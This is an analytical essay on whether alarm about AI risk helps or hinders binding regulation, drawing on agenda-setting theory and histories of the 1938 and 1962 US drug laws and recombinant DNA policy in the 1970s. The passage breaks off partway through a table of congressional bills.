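# Does Urgency About AI Risk Make Binding Regulation Easier or Harder?

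## How alarm turns into law, and how it fails to

Governments and companies have tried both binding rules for artificial intelligence (AI), which a court or an agency can enforce, and voluntary commitments, which are promises that companies or scientists can break without legal penalty. Many people who want binding rules also think that severe harm from AI is near. They expect that AI systems will soon help attackers build weapons or break into essential networks, or will escape their developers' control. Perceived imminence is the belief, among the public or officials, that a severe harm is near, and it may lead a legislature to act even if it is mistaken.

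Advocates often expect alarm of this kind to produce law. Some history supports them, since American legislatures have passed rules on medicines, school buildings and oil tankers after deaths or oil spills. Some critics think alarm makes governments speed up the development of a technology they might otherwise have regulated. Others accept that alarm produces laws but think the laws are bad. Political scientists have studied how alarm leads to law for half a century, mostly without AI in mind, and their terms make the dispute easier to follow.

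An issue reaches the agenda when officials give it serious attention. It becomes policy only when they choose one of several competing proposals and formally adopt it, which is how Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) defines successful adoption. Alarm might do a great deal to get an issue onto the agenda without helping any proposal get adopted.

### Kingdon's three streams

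The American political scientist John Kingdon based his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* on some 240 interviews in and around the US federal government, mostly about health and transport. As Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain in *Multiple streams analysis*, he treated noticing a problem, developing options and choosing one as separate streams that can run in any order and meet only briefly, if at all. He rejected the textbook picture of government, in which officials notice a problem, ask experts for options and then choose the best one.

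The problem stream consists of conditions that officials come to believe require action. Officials always face far more troubling conditions than they can attend to. Herweg, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *From policy theory to application*, list three things that catch their attention: a worsening indicator such as the unemployment rate, a sudden event, and feedback from existing programmes. Somebody still has to persuade officials that the condition is a problem for government. Kingdon thought that even a major event may fade quickly unless it reinforces a worry "already in the back of people's minds".

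Proposals develop slowly in the policy stream. Researchers, congressional staff, budget officials and interest-group analysts circulate ideas, hold hearings, draft bills and talk informally. An idea survives if specialists think it would work and fits their values, its cost looks tolerable, and the public and elected politicians might accept it. Kingdon called this process "softening", and it often makes a proposal smaller. Many surviving proposals were first developed for a different problem or for no particular problem.

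The politics stream covers the national mood, pressure from organised interests, and who holds office. Officials may agree that a problem is real and has a workable remedy but still have no motive to act, and often only an election gives them one.

A policy window is a short period in which a proposal has an unusual chance of adoption. A sudden change in the problem stream can open one, and so can a change of government. A proposal can pass only when all three streams are ready and someone joins them. That is the job of the policy entrepreneur, a person or group that keeps a proposal ready and attaches it to a problem when a window opens. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2017) makes the entrepreneur the central figure in this process. Kingdon gave entrepreneurs a more modest role, comparing them to surfers who wait for a big wave but cannot create one. Herweg and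 her co-authors add the political entrepreneur, an elected leader, such as a minister or influential legislator, who takes over the proposal and assembles a majority for it.

Most policy windows close before anyone passes a law. Commons Library's *Assessing and opening policy windows* summarizes Kingdon's reasons: the problem seems to have gone away or been dealt with, people conclude that the effort is making no progress, the crisis passes or a key official leaves, or no single proposal stands out from the others. Most of these stem from a difference in speed, because attention can shift to a new subject within days, while a proposal that both specialists and politicians will accept may take years. Urgency therefore acts strongly on the problem stream and perhaps on the politics stream, but it does little for the policy stream except help those who have already drafted a bill.

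### How attention decays, and how it jumps

The economist Anthony Downs described how alarm fades in "Up and Down with Ecology", a 1972 essay on the environmental movement. His issue-attention cycle has five stages. In the first, experts know about a problem but the public takes no notice. Then a dramatic event causes alarm, along with optimism that society can fix the problem quickly. In the third stage, people discover what the remedy would cost and who would have to pay. Interest then declines as some people lose heart, some feel threatened and others get bored. In the last stage, the issue gets little attention for a long time, though concern occasionally returns.

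Downs noticed that agencies and programmes founded in the enthusiastic stage usually survive after public attention fades. This is the best argument for legislating while people are frightened, because an enforceable rule keeps operating after its supporters have moved on. But people know least about the costs during the enthusiastic stage, so a legislature that acts then relies on its most optimistic estimate of them.

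Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, two political scientists who built partly on Kingdon, described policy change as more abrupt than he did. In their theory of punctuated equilibrium, policy barely moves for long stretches, then changes a great deal in short bursts. The cause is scarce attention. Legislatures can handle only a few subjects at once, so most areas stay in the hands of the specialists and interests who already run them, until a surge of outside attention upsets the arrangement. Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, contrast this with Kingdon's account, in which a proposal changes gradually until it fits existing practice. Baumgartner and Jones think a radical idea can sometimes skip this softening by moving to a committee, court or agency less committed to the old policy.

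If Kingdon is right, advocates of AI regulation who have no worked-out bill when alarm rises will miss the chance to use it. Baumgartner and Jones's account suggests instead that a new enough forum might adopt a bold measure at short notice, although nobody would have tested whether it works.

### What makes a disaster count

The political scientist Thomas Birkland originally defined a focusing event as a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event that draws public and official attention to a problem. In his lecture slides *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, Birkland (2005) describes it as an event that is harmful or potentially harmful, affects a particular community, and becomes known to ordinary people and elites almost simultaneously. The last condition matters because it prevents officials and companies from managing the news before it spreads.

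In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to explain why only some disasters change policy. He modelled attention to a disaster as depending on several things he could observe: media coverage, damage and deaths, the scope of the event, how many people and groups mobilised to speak about it, and the tone of what they said about existing policy. The model fitted earthquakes better than hurricanes. Both cause plenty of physical destruction, so that could hardly be the reason. Birkland argued that politics and ideas mattered more with earthquakes.

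California's earthquake laws are an example of what Birkland meant. After the San Francisco earthquake of 1906, local boosters mostly denied the problem, but scientists founded the Seismological Society of America that same year. When an earthquake wrecked school buildings in Long Beach in 1933, the state passed the Field Act on school construction within the year. The San Fernando earthquake of 1971 led to laws on building near faults in 1972, on hospitals in 1973 and on a state seismic commission in 1975. By then engineers and seismologists formed a large professional community. With allies such as Senator Alan Cranston and Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, they obtained a national earthquake programme in 1977. Hurricanes had no comparable lobby of experts, and the equivalent national programme for wind hazards came only in 2004. Birkland thought only one hurricane, Andrew,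 which struck Florida in 1992, had changed state policy as much as the earthquakes had.

He offered other reasons for the difference. Large earthquakes kept hitting the same state, which gave it practice in learning from them. Reducing earthquake damage is mostly a matter of engineering, whereas reducing hurricane damage means restricting where people build, which voters dislike. Nobody can predict earthquakes, so people dread them more and have more reason to build safely beforehand. Hurricanes come with days of warning, and coastal communities have learned to evacuate, which has partly taken the place of prevention.

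A comparison of testimony in Congress gives reason to doubt that disasters reliably lead to preventive laws. When witnesses discussed a specific earthquake, their leading topic was relief for the victims. The national programme to reduce earthquake damage was the leading topic only when no specific earthquake was under discussion. For hurricanes, relief led in both situations. This evidence suggests that people alarmed by a recent disaster ask Congress for money and repairs, while those who work steadily on prevention make the case for it in quieter years.

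Oil spills and nuclear accidents differ politically from natural disasters because identifiable companies are behind them. In Birkland's assessment, the wreck of the tanker Exxon Valdez off Alaska in 1989 led to heavy mobilisation and a dispute over whether to blame an act of God, a drunken captain or government interference. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year, after more than a decade of argument over earlier bills. Nuclear power, by contrast, already had organised opponents when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. Opponents pointed to the meltdown, supporters pointed to the containment building that had held, and few people on either side changed their minds. AI probably resembles these two hazards more than the natural ones, because it has an industry that people can blame and that can defend itself.

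### Harms that have happened and harms that people forecast

The previous paragraphs all concern visible damage. Much of the urgency about AI comes instead from experts, companies or officials who forecast a severe harm and ask for rules before it arrives.

Birkland's definition of a focusing event includes events that are only potentially harmful, and *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia article on focusing events, notes that such events can reveal harms still to come. A warning shot, the AI debate's term for an incident serious enough to alarm people but not catastrophic, would qualify, though whether governments act on warning shots is disputed. A forecast without an event works more like one of Kingdon's indicators, a number or trend that somebody has to interpret. Campaigners sometimes use a symbol in place of the missing event. Herweg and colleagues cite Knut, a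 polar bear born in the Berlin Zoo, who came to stand for global warming in German climate politics.

Political scientists concentrated on harms that had already happened, partly because these were easier to study. An earthquake has a date, a death toll and a record of the hearings that followed, so a researcher can count what changed. A forecast builds up over years, and its supporters and critics disagree about when it began to matter. Kingdon's chosen fields, health and transport, likewise offered plenty of statistics and accidents. Researchers in this field turned to technology policy late. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, applied the three streams framework to 63 federal AI documents from 2016 to 2020 and remarked that scholars had rarely used it for technology.

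Kingdon's framework also has a conceptual gap. It deals chiefly with ambiguity, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe as having more than one way to think about the same problem. After an oil spill, people agree that oil spilled but disagree about what it means. When a harm is only forecast, they also disagree about the facts. Hemesath (2025) argues in *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process* that the framework's narrow idea of ambiguity leaves out such situations, in which the knowledge itself is highly uncertain.

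Perceived imminence should matter more for forecasts than for past harms. Herweg and her co-authors observe that officials are much more likely to take up a problem that threatens their re-election. Their example is Gerhard Schröder's government in Germany, which had promised to cut unemployment to a specific figure but turned to the problem only half a year before the next election. A harm expected in thirty years doesn't threaten the re-election of anyone now in office, while one expected within three years falls within their current terms.

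But legislators who act on a forecast have no testimony from victims and no wreckage to examine, so they must guess how the failure will happen. The Field Act, by contrast, could address the way particular schools had collapsed. And if a rule based on a forecast works, critics can say afterwards that the danger was never real.

### Does urgency open the window, close it, or spoil the law?

On the hopeful view, urgency opens policy windows. Alarm gives officials a reason to look at a problem now and to fear blame if they do nothing, and it makes it less politically risky to oppose a rich industry. Kingdon's account supports this up to a point, provided a finished proposal is ready when the window opens.

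People who think urgency closes windows have at least five mechanisms in mind, and these can operate together.

Race logic is the most direct way alarm can fail to produce law. An official who believes powerful AI is two years away may conclude that any rule would let a rival country get it first. The official shares the safety advocate's belief about timing but treats it as a reason for subsidies and speed. Kingdon's followers would call this ambiguity, since no fact about the technology settles which interpretation prevails. Advocates of rules can answer that a race makes accidents more likely and so strengthens the case for limits, but this answer usually requires some way to bind the rival as well.

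Alarm can also hinder regulation by making people fatalistic. Someone convinced that a harm is enormous and nearly here may decide that nothing can stop it. In *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process*, Mucciaroni writes that poverty stayed off the American agenda for decades partly because people believed that government could do nothing about it. When people can't conceive of a remedy for a problem, they treat it as a condition to live with rather than a matter for policy. Forecasts that the harm is very close carry this risk even when the forecaster intends a call to action, because a statute normally takes years to write and enforce.

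Voluntary pledges can end an opportunity to pass binding law by appearing to fix the problem. Companies can sign one within weeks without a legislative vote, so officials under pressure to respond have good reason to accept it. The alarm then subsides before anybody has drafted an enforceable requirement. But pledges may also make binding law easier by giving lawmakers a tested text that they can later make compulsory, so the existence of a pledge does not show that it displaced a law. Stronger evidence would be a bill losing support after the pledge appeared, or politicians citing the pledge as their reason for waiting.

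Polarisation affects the politics stream. When one party or movement adopts an alarm as its own, the other has a reason to dismiss it, and each new incident confirms what both sides already thought. The response to Three Mile Island roughly followed this pattern. Polarisation hurts a law's chances most when it needs votes from both parties, as most federal laws in the United States do.

Forecasts carry a distinct risk of lost credibility, because a dated prediction can fail in public and officials who used their influence to support it will remember. Earthquake policy is a partial counterexample. In the mid-1970s some specialists believed that earthquake prediction was beginning to succeed, which helped the case for the national programme of 1977. Birkland recorded that decades later prediction was still impossible, but the programme had survived. A mistaken forecast would probably sink a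 bill still in committee, even though a law already in force can outlast the forecast that helped to pass it.

The remaining claim accepts that urgency opens policy windows but holds that it makes the resulting laws worse. Crisis legislation, meaning a statute passed quickly in response to a disaster or scandal, skips the long testing that proposals usually get in the policy stream. The legal scholar Roberta Romano has made this criticism of American financial laws. Kingdon's framework helps explain how it might happen. When a major bill is certain to move, people try to attach their ready-made proposals to it, whether or not these address the crisis. The best-prepared party may be the industry in question, and the result is then regulatory capture, in which businesses shape the rules that govern them in their own interest. Slow lawmaking doesn't reliably prevent this, because it gives lobbyists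 years to influence a proposal, and one that has been cut back until everyone accepts it may no longer constrain the industry.

### Windows that nobody sees until a law has passed

A serious objection to this reasoning is that no outcome could count against it. If a law passes after an alarm, the analyst says that a window was open, and if none passes, that the window was closed or the streams were not ready. Cairney and Zahariadis themselves warn of a "deus ex machina", an explanation brought in after the event to fit the outcome. Mucciaroni goes further and argues that the whole model cannot be falsified, because anything on the agenda is by definition something that powerful people consider a problem, and it could hardly have got there in a political climate that forbade it. He also thinks the model explains when agendas change better than why, and that it neglects slower forces such as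 institutions, political culture and the effects of earlier policy.

Published research gives the objection considerable support. "A River Runs Through It", a 2016 meta-review by Michael Jones and colleagues, started from 1,933 publications since 2000 that cited Kingdon and found that only 311 seriously applied his framework. Of those, 88 per cent were qualitative, about a third discussed all five of the framework's main concepts, and 39 stated clear hypotheses. Cairney and Jones then closely read 41 studies, most from a list that Zahariadis, a leading advocate of the approach, had compiled to show it at its best. Three of the 41 tested hypotheses, but they used different methods on different questions, so their results do not form a body of knowledge.

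Two of those tests still bear on urgency. Michael Howlett's study of Canadian federal politics found that routine windows, which follow elections and other scheduled events, were far more common than random ones, so alarm may lead to law less often than its vividness suggests. Scott Robinson and Warren Eller surveyed participants in violence prevention in Texas schools and found that the same people worked on both problems and solutions, which weakens Kingdon's assumption that the streams run separately.

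Birkland's earthquake history has the same problem to a small degree. One of his tables starts from laws that passed and pairs each with an earthquake. It links the national act of 1977 to several earthquakes, including the Alaskan earthquake of 1964, but thirteen years is a long time for a policy window to stay open. The denial that followed the 1906 earthquake deserves as much weight in this history as the successes.

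As a remedy, Herweg and her co-authors propose that the analyst should define a ready stream without reference to the outcome, using three criteria: evidence that officials regarded the condition as a problem, at least one proposal that specialists considered workable and affordable, and a named politician willing to build a majority. The analyst should then look for windows that opened without leading to policy change. Zahariadis did so for the 1993 privatisation of British Rail, which he traced through four political windows and two problem windows that opened between 1974 and 1992. By comparing failed and successful attempts to join the streams, he could see how much depended on the entrepreneurs' position and strategy. Six windows are a small sample, but a sample that includes failures can at least provide evidence against the theory.

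### Three questions for every alarm

The same discipline suits claims about AI. It means asking three questions, in the same order, about alarms that ended in a statute and those that did not.

Hearings, speeches, new bills and officials' statements can show that urgency put the issue on the agenda if they change after the alarm and the people involved refer to it. If attention to the issue was already rising before the alarm, that rise needs a different explanation.

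Alarm has turned into law only if a binding rule followed, so pledges, guidelines and expressions of concern do not count. It also matters whether the bill existed before the alarm, because helping to pass a stalled bill is different from prompting a new one. The date of passage can mislead as well. Cairney and Jones note that governments sometimes adopt a vague solution and leave the detailed one to another round of bargaining, perhaps at another level of government. An alarm can therefore produce a statute whose real obligations are still undecided when attention has moved on.

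Whether the rule was any good is the hardest question to judge, and people who disagree about the danger will disagree about the answer. We can check whether the rule addresses the harm that caused the alarm, whether the agency in charge has the knowledge and money to enforce it, who asked for the rule's exemptions, and whether the legislature later had to repair, postpone or repeal it. Speed of passage alone doesn't show whether a rule is good. California wrote the Field Act within months of the Long Beach earthquake, and calling it bad for that reason would assume that laws written quickly are bad, which is the point in dispute.

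## US drug laws of 1938 and 1962: disasters that carried existing bills

Congress rewrote American drug law in 1938 and 1962, each time after a medicine had killed people or caused birth defects. In both cases, a senator's bill was already struggling in Congress before the disaster. Comparing each bill with the law passed afterward gives a fair idea of what the disaster contributed.

### The bill of 1933

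Under a 1906 law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then part of the Department of Agriculture, could act against adulterated or mislabelled medicines, but it could not stop the sale of a medicine merely because the medicine was dangerous. In March 1933, soon after Franklin Roosevelt became president, Assistant Secretary of Agriculture Rexford Tugwell set a small group to work on a replacement. Cavers, one of the group's outside advisers, later wrote the law's history in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* (1939). He calls himself "a biased judge", but his account includes many dates and votes.

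Royal Copeland, a New York senator and physician, introduced the bill on 12 June 1933 without having read all of it. Makers of branded remedies objected to the FDA's power to seize a suspect product in many places at once. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which already policed advertising, lobbied against giving the FDA authority over drug advertising. Apple growers, whose fruit carried traces of lead and arsenic spray, wanted judges to be able to overturn official limits on poison residues. Most newspapers ignored the bill, probably because publishers feared losing advertising revenue. Cavers found that the bill reached the front page of the New York Times only once in five years, in a story about a disturbance in the Senate galleries.

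The FDA tried to create alarm with an exhibition of products that the old law allowed, which a reporter named the Chamber of Horrors. According to *Part II* of the FDA's official history, the exhibits included a radium tonic that slowly killed its users and an eyelash dye that had blinded at least one woman. The campaign therefore publicized deaths and injuries from early on, but this did not get the bill passed.

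The bill nearly became law in 1936. Both houses approved versions of it, but on 20 June the House rejected a compromise on advertising by 190 votes to 70, and the session ended without a law. Copeland started again the following January. The Senate passed his new bill on 9 March 1937, but the House took no action on it for the rest of the year.

### The elixir

In the summer of 1937, a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported demand for a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug against bacterial infections. The company's chief chemist found that it dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance and began shipping it in early September. The American Medical Association (AMA) heard of deaths on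 11 October, and the FDA heard three days later. The FDA assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to track down the drug, and they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. Cavers, writing soon afterwards, put the deaths at between 73 and somewhat over 90. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* gives the figure now usually cited, 105 deaths, of whom 71 were adults and 34 were children.

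Selling an untested poison as medicine was legal. The FDA could seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied an alcoholic solution and this one contained no alcohol. Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, had helped draft the 1933 bill. He complained publicly that his agency had to rely on a "technical and trivial charge of misbranding", and he used the deaths to argue for a new law.

But Cavers thought it quite possible that the poisonings would have happened even if Congress had already passed one of the earlier versions of Copeland's bill, because none of them required anyone to examine a drug before it went on sale. The drafters of 1933 had been told to keep the existing administrative framework, in which the FDA mostly acted against products already on sale. Looking back, Cavers thought Congress would not have accepted a general licensing system, and he doubted that the science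 was ready for one. Shortly after the poisonings, Copeland introduced a separate bill to keep new drugs off the market until the government had found them safe. Representative Virgil Chapman of Kentucky wrote a fuller version, and a House committee added it to the main bill.

Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938. It required manufacturers to file an application for each new drug, with reports of safety investigations, the drug's full composition, a description of the manufacturing process, samples and proposed labels. The company could start selling the drug if officials did not object within 60 days, a period they could extend to 180 days. These rules took effect immediately, while most of the Act took effect a year later. The Act also required adequate directions and warnings on medicines, brought cosmetics and medical devices under federal control, and authorised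 factory inspections.

### Did the deaths pass the law?

Scholars often explain new regulation as the result of a disaster that rouses the public, which then forces politicians to act. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) examines this "tragedy narrative" through the 1938 Act, using the records of the FDA and the congressional committees, Copeland's papers, the AMA's archives and the transcripts of four sets of hearings. The hearings date from 1933 to 1935, at least two years before the elixir deaths, so an explanation that starts with the deaths leaves out those years.

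Official accounts attribute the Act to the tragedy. The FDA says public outcry reshaped the drug provisions and "propelled the bill itself through Congress". Cavers credits the deaths with the new-drug section but not with the Act as a whole. He saw "seldom reason to doubt that some new law would be passed" and thought the fight was over how weak it would be.

The dates lend Cavers some support. In January 1938 the House voted to leave drug advertising with the FTC, and the Senate gave way in March, which settled the dispute that had defeated the bill in 1936. The FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* also says that this dispute had held up passage. The bill may therefore have moved in 1938 partly because some of its strongest opponents had got what they wanted. The bargaining also continued after the deaths. On 1 June, more than seven months after the poisonings became known,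 the House passed the bill with a clause on court review for the apple growers, although Secretary of Agriculture Henry Wallace had warned that the old law would be better than a new one containing that clause. Negotiators from the two houses then softened the clause. Representatives would probably have been more careful if voters had been watching closely.

Still, the House had not acted on the bill since March 1937, and both chambers demanded official reports on the poisonings. Ballentine writes that the incident "hastened" the Act, which seems about right. Without the deaths, the bill would probably have been delayed another year or two, and it would almost certainly have lacked its most important section.

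### Thalidomide and the Kefauver bill

In 1959 Estes Kefauver, a Democratic senator from Tennessee who chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, opened hearings on the drug industry, starting with the price of medicines. FDA historian John Swann, interviewed for the agency's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, says the subject widened when a former company executive criticised the industry's advertising and added that some of the products didn't work. In 1961 Kefauver introduced a bill that included stronger FDA control over drug trials. The industry, the AMA, many medical researchers and some Democrats opposed it, and the White House did not back it.

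Thalidomide was a sedative introduced in 1956 by the German company Chemie Grünenthal. Doctors in many countries also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. The William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati applied to sell it in the United States on 12 September 1960. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and physician who had just joined the FDA. She thought the evidence read more like testimonials than clinical research, and she wanted data on long-term toxicity. Under the 1938 law, the drug would have become legal after 60 days unless she acted, so she returned the application as incomplete. Merrell complained to her superiors, who supported her. Early in 1961 she learned from a British medical journal that the drug might damage nerves, and she asked for proof that it was safe in pregnancy.

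Late that year doctors in Germany and Australia independently linked thalidomide to an outbreak of severe limb defects in newborn babies. The drug came off the German market, and in March 1962 Merrell withdrew its American application. Helen Taussig, a paediatric cardiologist who had seen the children in Europe, described them to FDA officials in April and then to Congress. A few news reports followed, then coverage died down. In July Kefauver's staff gave the story of Kelsey's refusal to the Washington Post, which put it on the front page. In August President Kennedy warned the country that people might still have the pills in their medicine cabinets. Congress passed the Kefauver–Harris Amendments on 10 October.

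| | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Kefauver–Harris Amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation began | Drafting, March 1933 | Hearings, 1959 |
| First bill | June 1933 | 1961 |
| Alarm | October 1937 | July 1962 |
| Law | June 1938 | October 1962 |
| Time from alarm to law | About eight months | About three months |

Thalidomide does not neatly fit Birkland's idea of a focusing event, because the public and officials did not learn of it at the same time. The essential facts were available for more than half a year before they caused any alarm in the United States. Kefauver's staff, who already had a bill, chose when to release the story and chose a version with an American heroine. They came close to creating the kind of opportunity that Kingdon thought policy entrepreneurs could only exploit.

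### A safety failure and a rule about efficacy

The main new requirement in the amendments was that companies provide substantial evidence, from well-controlled trials run by qualified experts, that a drug worked. But thalidomide was unsafe; nobody had complained that it failed as a sedative, and an official had used the 1938 law to keep it off the American market. *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, makes this point and adds that no study known to its authors shows drugs to be safer now than they were then.

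The objection applies to the efficacy requirement but not to the whole law. Merrell had given thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors as an investigational drug, and they gave it to nearly 20,000 patients, including over 600 pregnant women. The FDA identified 17 children with thalidomide injuries in the United States. Swann attributes about ten of them to this distribution and the rest to pills that parents had brought from abroad. *Orphans in the Market* explains that before 1962 a company could send an experimental drug freely to qualified investigators as long as the label said what it was. The amendments addressed this kind of distribution by giving the FDA closer control of trials and, with some exceptions, requiring patients' informed consent. They also removed the weakest point in Americans' protection, the automatic approval that had forced Kelsey to keep returning the application.

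The efficacy rule came from Kefauver's hearings. It was more closely related to safety than it looks, because the FDA had already sometimes required proof of efficacy, reasoning that a useless drug is dangerous to a patient who could have taken a good one. Congress dropped the price controls in Kefauver's original bill. Alarm about deformed babies thus helped pass one of his existing proposals but did nothing for his original goal of controlling drug prices.

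### Peltzman's bill for the efficacy rule

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman tried to calculate what the amendments had cost. He used the record before 1962 to estimate how many new drugs would have appeared without them, and compared that with the number that did. He then estimated the value of the missing drugs from what people paid for new ones, and counted as a benefit any money the law had stopped patients wasting on useless drugs.

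By his figures, new chemical entities, meaning drugs based on a compound that nobody had marketed before, fell from an average of 42 a year in 1951–1962 to 16 a year in 1963–1970. Other new drugs, such as new combinations of existing compounds, fell from 298 a year to 94. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), an admiring profile in a libertarian magazine, reports that he also found that the cost of developing a drug doubled, that weaker competition added $50 million a year to what consumers paid, and that the amendments did not reduce the incidence of ineffective drugs. He put the net loss from preventable sickness and death at $300–400 million a year.

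McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on the calculation, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, in the Journal of Political Economy. Comparing two periods cannot by itself separate the law's effect from that of everything else that changed. In Peltzman's series, the "other" drugs were already declining before the amendments, from 352 a year in 1955–58 to 239 in 1959–62. Genuinely new compounds showed no such decline, so the objection is weaker for them.

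The 1962 amendments required the FDA to review every new drug it had approved on safety grounds alone since 1938, and it eventually judged about a third of them ineffective. If a similar share of new compounds was worthless, the law could have removed 14 of the 42 a year without depriving patients of effective drugs. That would still leave 28, well above the 16 that appeared. The calculation is crude, since the review covered all kinds of new drugs, not just new compounds, but it suggests that the law also blocked or delayed useful ones.

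Peltzman's monetary estimate is less reliable because it is based on the price people paid as a guide to what a drug was worth to them, which patients and doctors often can't judge. According to a 1977 essay on drug regulation in the Cato Institute's archive, companies made broader claims and gave fewer warnings in Latin America, where regulation was looser, than in the United States.

Later work has mostly supported Peltzman's claim that the regulation had a cost. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, found that regulation was a major reason for the higher costs and risks of developing drugs, and that innovation had become more concentrated in large multinational companies. The industry had fought the bill, so this is hardly regulatory capture, but the biggest firms may have ended up with less competition. *Peltzman Revisited* examined modern cases and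 found unprecedented net benefits from the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020. That fits Peltzman's view that delay is expensive, though a pandemic vaccine is an extreme example.

### Agenda, binding rule and quality

Drug regulation was already on the agenda before each disaster. Copeland's bill was in its third Congress when the elixir went on sale, and Kefauver's hearings had begun about three years before the Post's story. Urgency did add narrower questions to the agenda: safety checks before sale in 1937, and the handling of experimental drugs in 1962.

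Binding rules that the FDA could enforce followed both disasters. In each case the harm had already happened and doctors could count the victims, so these episodes are better evidence of how warning shots affect regulation than of how forecasts do.

The part of the 1938 Act that Congress wrote most hastily has the best record. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* (2026) criticises Congress for hurriedly adopting animal tests that nobody had validated as a guide to human reactions. But Ballentine notes that a few simple animal tests would have shown that the elixir was toxic, and in 1960 the same section of the Act gave Kelsey the legal means to hold back thalidomide.

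The 1962 amendments are harder to judge. They closed gaps in the control of drug trials and led the FDA to identify hundreds of ineffective medicines, but they probably also kept some good ones from patients. Congress did not seriously address approval delays until 1992, when it let the FDA charge companies fees to fund reviews if the agency met performance goals. By the FDA's account, the argument over delays then died down.

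## Recombinant DNA, 1974–1979: a pause, guidelines and no statute

Both drug laws followed injuries that doctors could count. In the 1970s, American biologists raised an alarm about recombinant DNA, a laboratory technique that had not harmed anyone. Congress worked for about two years on bills to control it but passed none.

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from one species to DNA from another, usually so that a bacterium will copy it. They feared that an altered bacterium might escape and spread antibiotic resistance, a toxin or a cancer-causing gene, especially because the usual laboratory bacterium, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut.

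### Scientists stop their own experiments

In 1971 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with DNA from a monkey virus that caused tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned to object, and Berg put off placing the hybrid in *E. coli*. By 1973 a new enzyme had made such combinations much easier, and scientists at a Gordon Conference, a summer research meeting in New England, voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, who chaired the meeting, published the request in *Science* that September.

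The Academy turned to Berg, and in July 1974 he and his colleagues published a letter asking scientists worldwide to defer experiments that might give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and experiments that joined DNA from animal viruses to other DNA able to copy itself. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, to write guidelines, and called for an international conference.

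About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. The sixteen invited journalists had agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes three days of mostly technical talks, during which the geneticist Joshua Lederberg voiced worries about recommendations "crystallizing into legislation". On the last evening, a panel of lawyers told the scientists that they could face lawsuits and that the secretary of labor might gain authority over their rules. Fredrickson thinks this made them more determined to show that they could finish the job themselves. The next day they agreed to resume work under safeguards, and only four or five people voted against the final statement. An NIH advisory committee met a day later and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

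Donald Fredrickson became NIH director later that year and issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976. They prohibited some experiments and sorted the rest by presumed risk. The lowest level of physical containment, P1, was that of an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory. A P3 laboratory drew air inward so that nothing would drift out, and in a P4 laboratory scientists worked through gloves fixed into airtight cabinets. For some experiments, the guidelines also required weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

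The law required NIH to assess the environmental effects before issuing the guidelines. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson explains that he did not wait because the promises made at Asilomar were "losing their hold on the scientists" and opponents in several towns were threatening to regulate or ban the research themselves.

### Cambridge makes its own rule

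One of those towns was Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory. Some of Harvard's own biologists objected, and a Boston newspaper put the dispute on its cover on 8 June 1976. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler 2025) describes how the story reached Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had long enjoyed fighting the university and had once proposed paving Harvard Yard for parking. Vellucci held public hearings and treated the laboratory as a question of public health, over which Massachusetts cities have broad powers.

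That summer the city council imposed a three-month moratorium, which it later extended by four months. Accounts differ on whether it covered all recombinant DNA work or only P3 and P4 work. Time's *Doomsday* reported that Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had agreed to the moratorium at the council's request, so it may have been closer to a pledge than to a binding rule.

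The council also appointed a review board made up mostly of people with no background in the subject, among them a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who sold heating oil. The board heard more than 75 hours of testimony and recommended letting the research go ahead. In February 1977 the council turned this advice into a binding ordinance, which required compliance with the NIH guidelines, added some restrictions, banned P4 work and created a city biohazards committee. David Baltimore, an MIT virologist who had helped organise Asilomar, complained that it forbade research he could legally do under the NIH guidelines.

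Five other towns, including Berkeley and Princeton, made the guidelines compulsory, as did New York State and Maryland.

### The bills in Congress

Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts complained after Asilomar that scientists were making public policy in private. His first bill would have set up only a commission to study new science. Congressional interest grew after NIH issued its guidelines, partly because they made the gaps in coverage obvious. In 1977 a committee of federal agencies concluded that extending the rules to industry would require a new law.

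| Bill | Sponsors | Contents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2515, 1975 | Kennedy, with two Republicans | Study commission | Passed the Senate in May 1976, died in the House |
| S. 621 and a House companion, February 1977 | Senator Dale Bumpers, Representative Richard Ottinger | Federal regulation, with fines of up to $10,000 and a year in prison | No floor vote |
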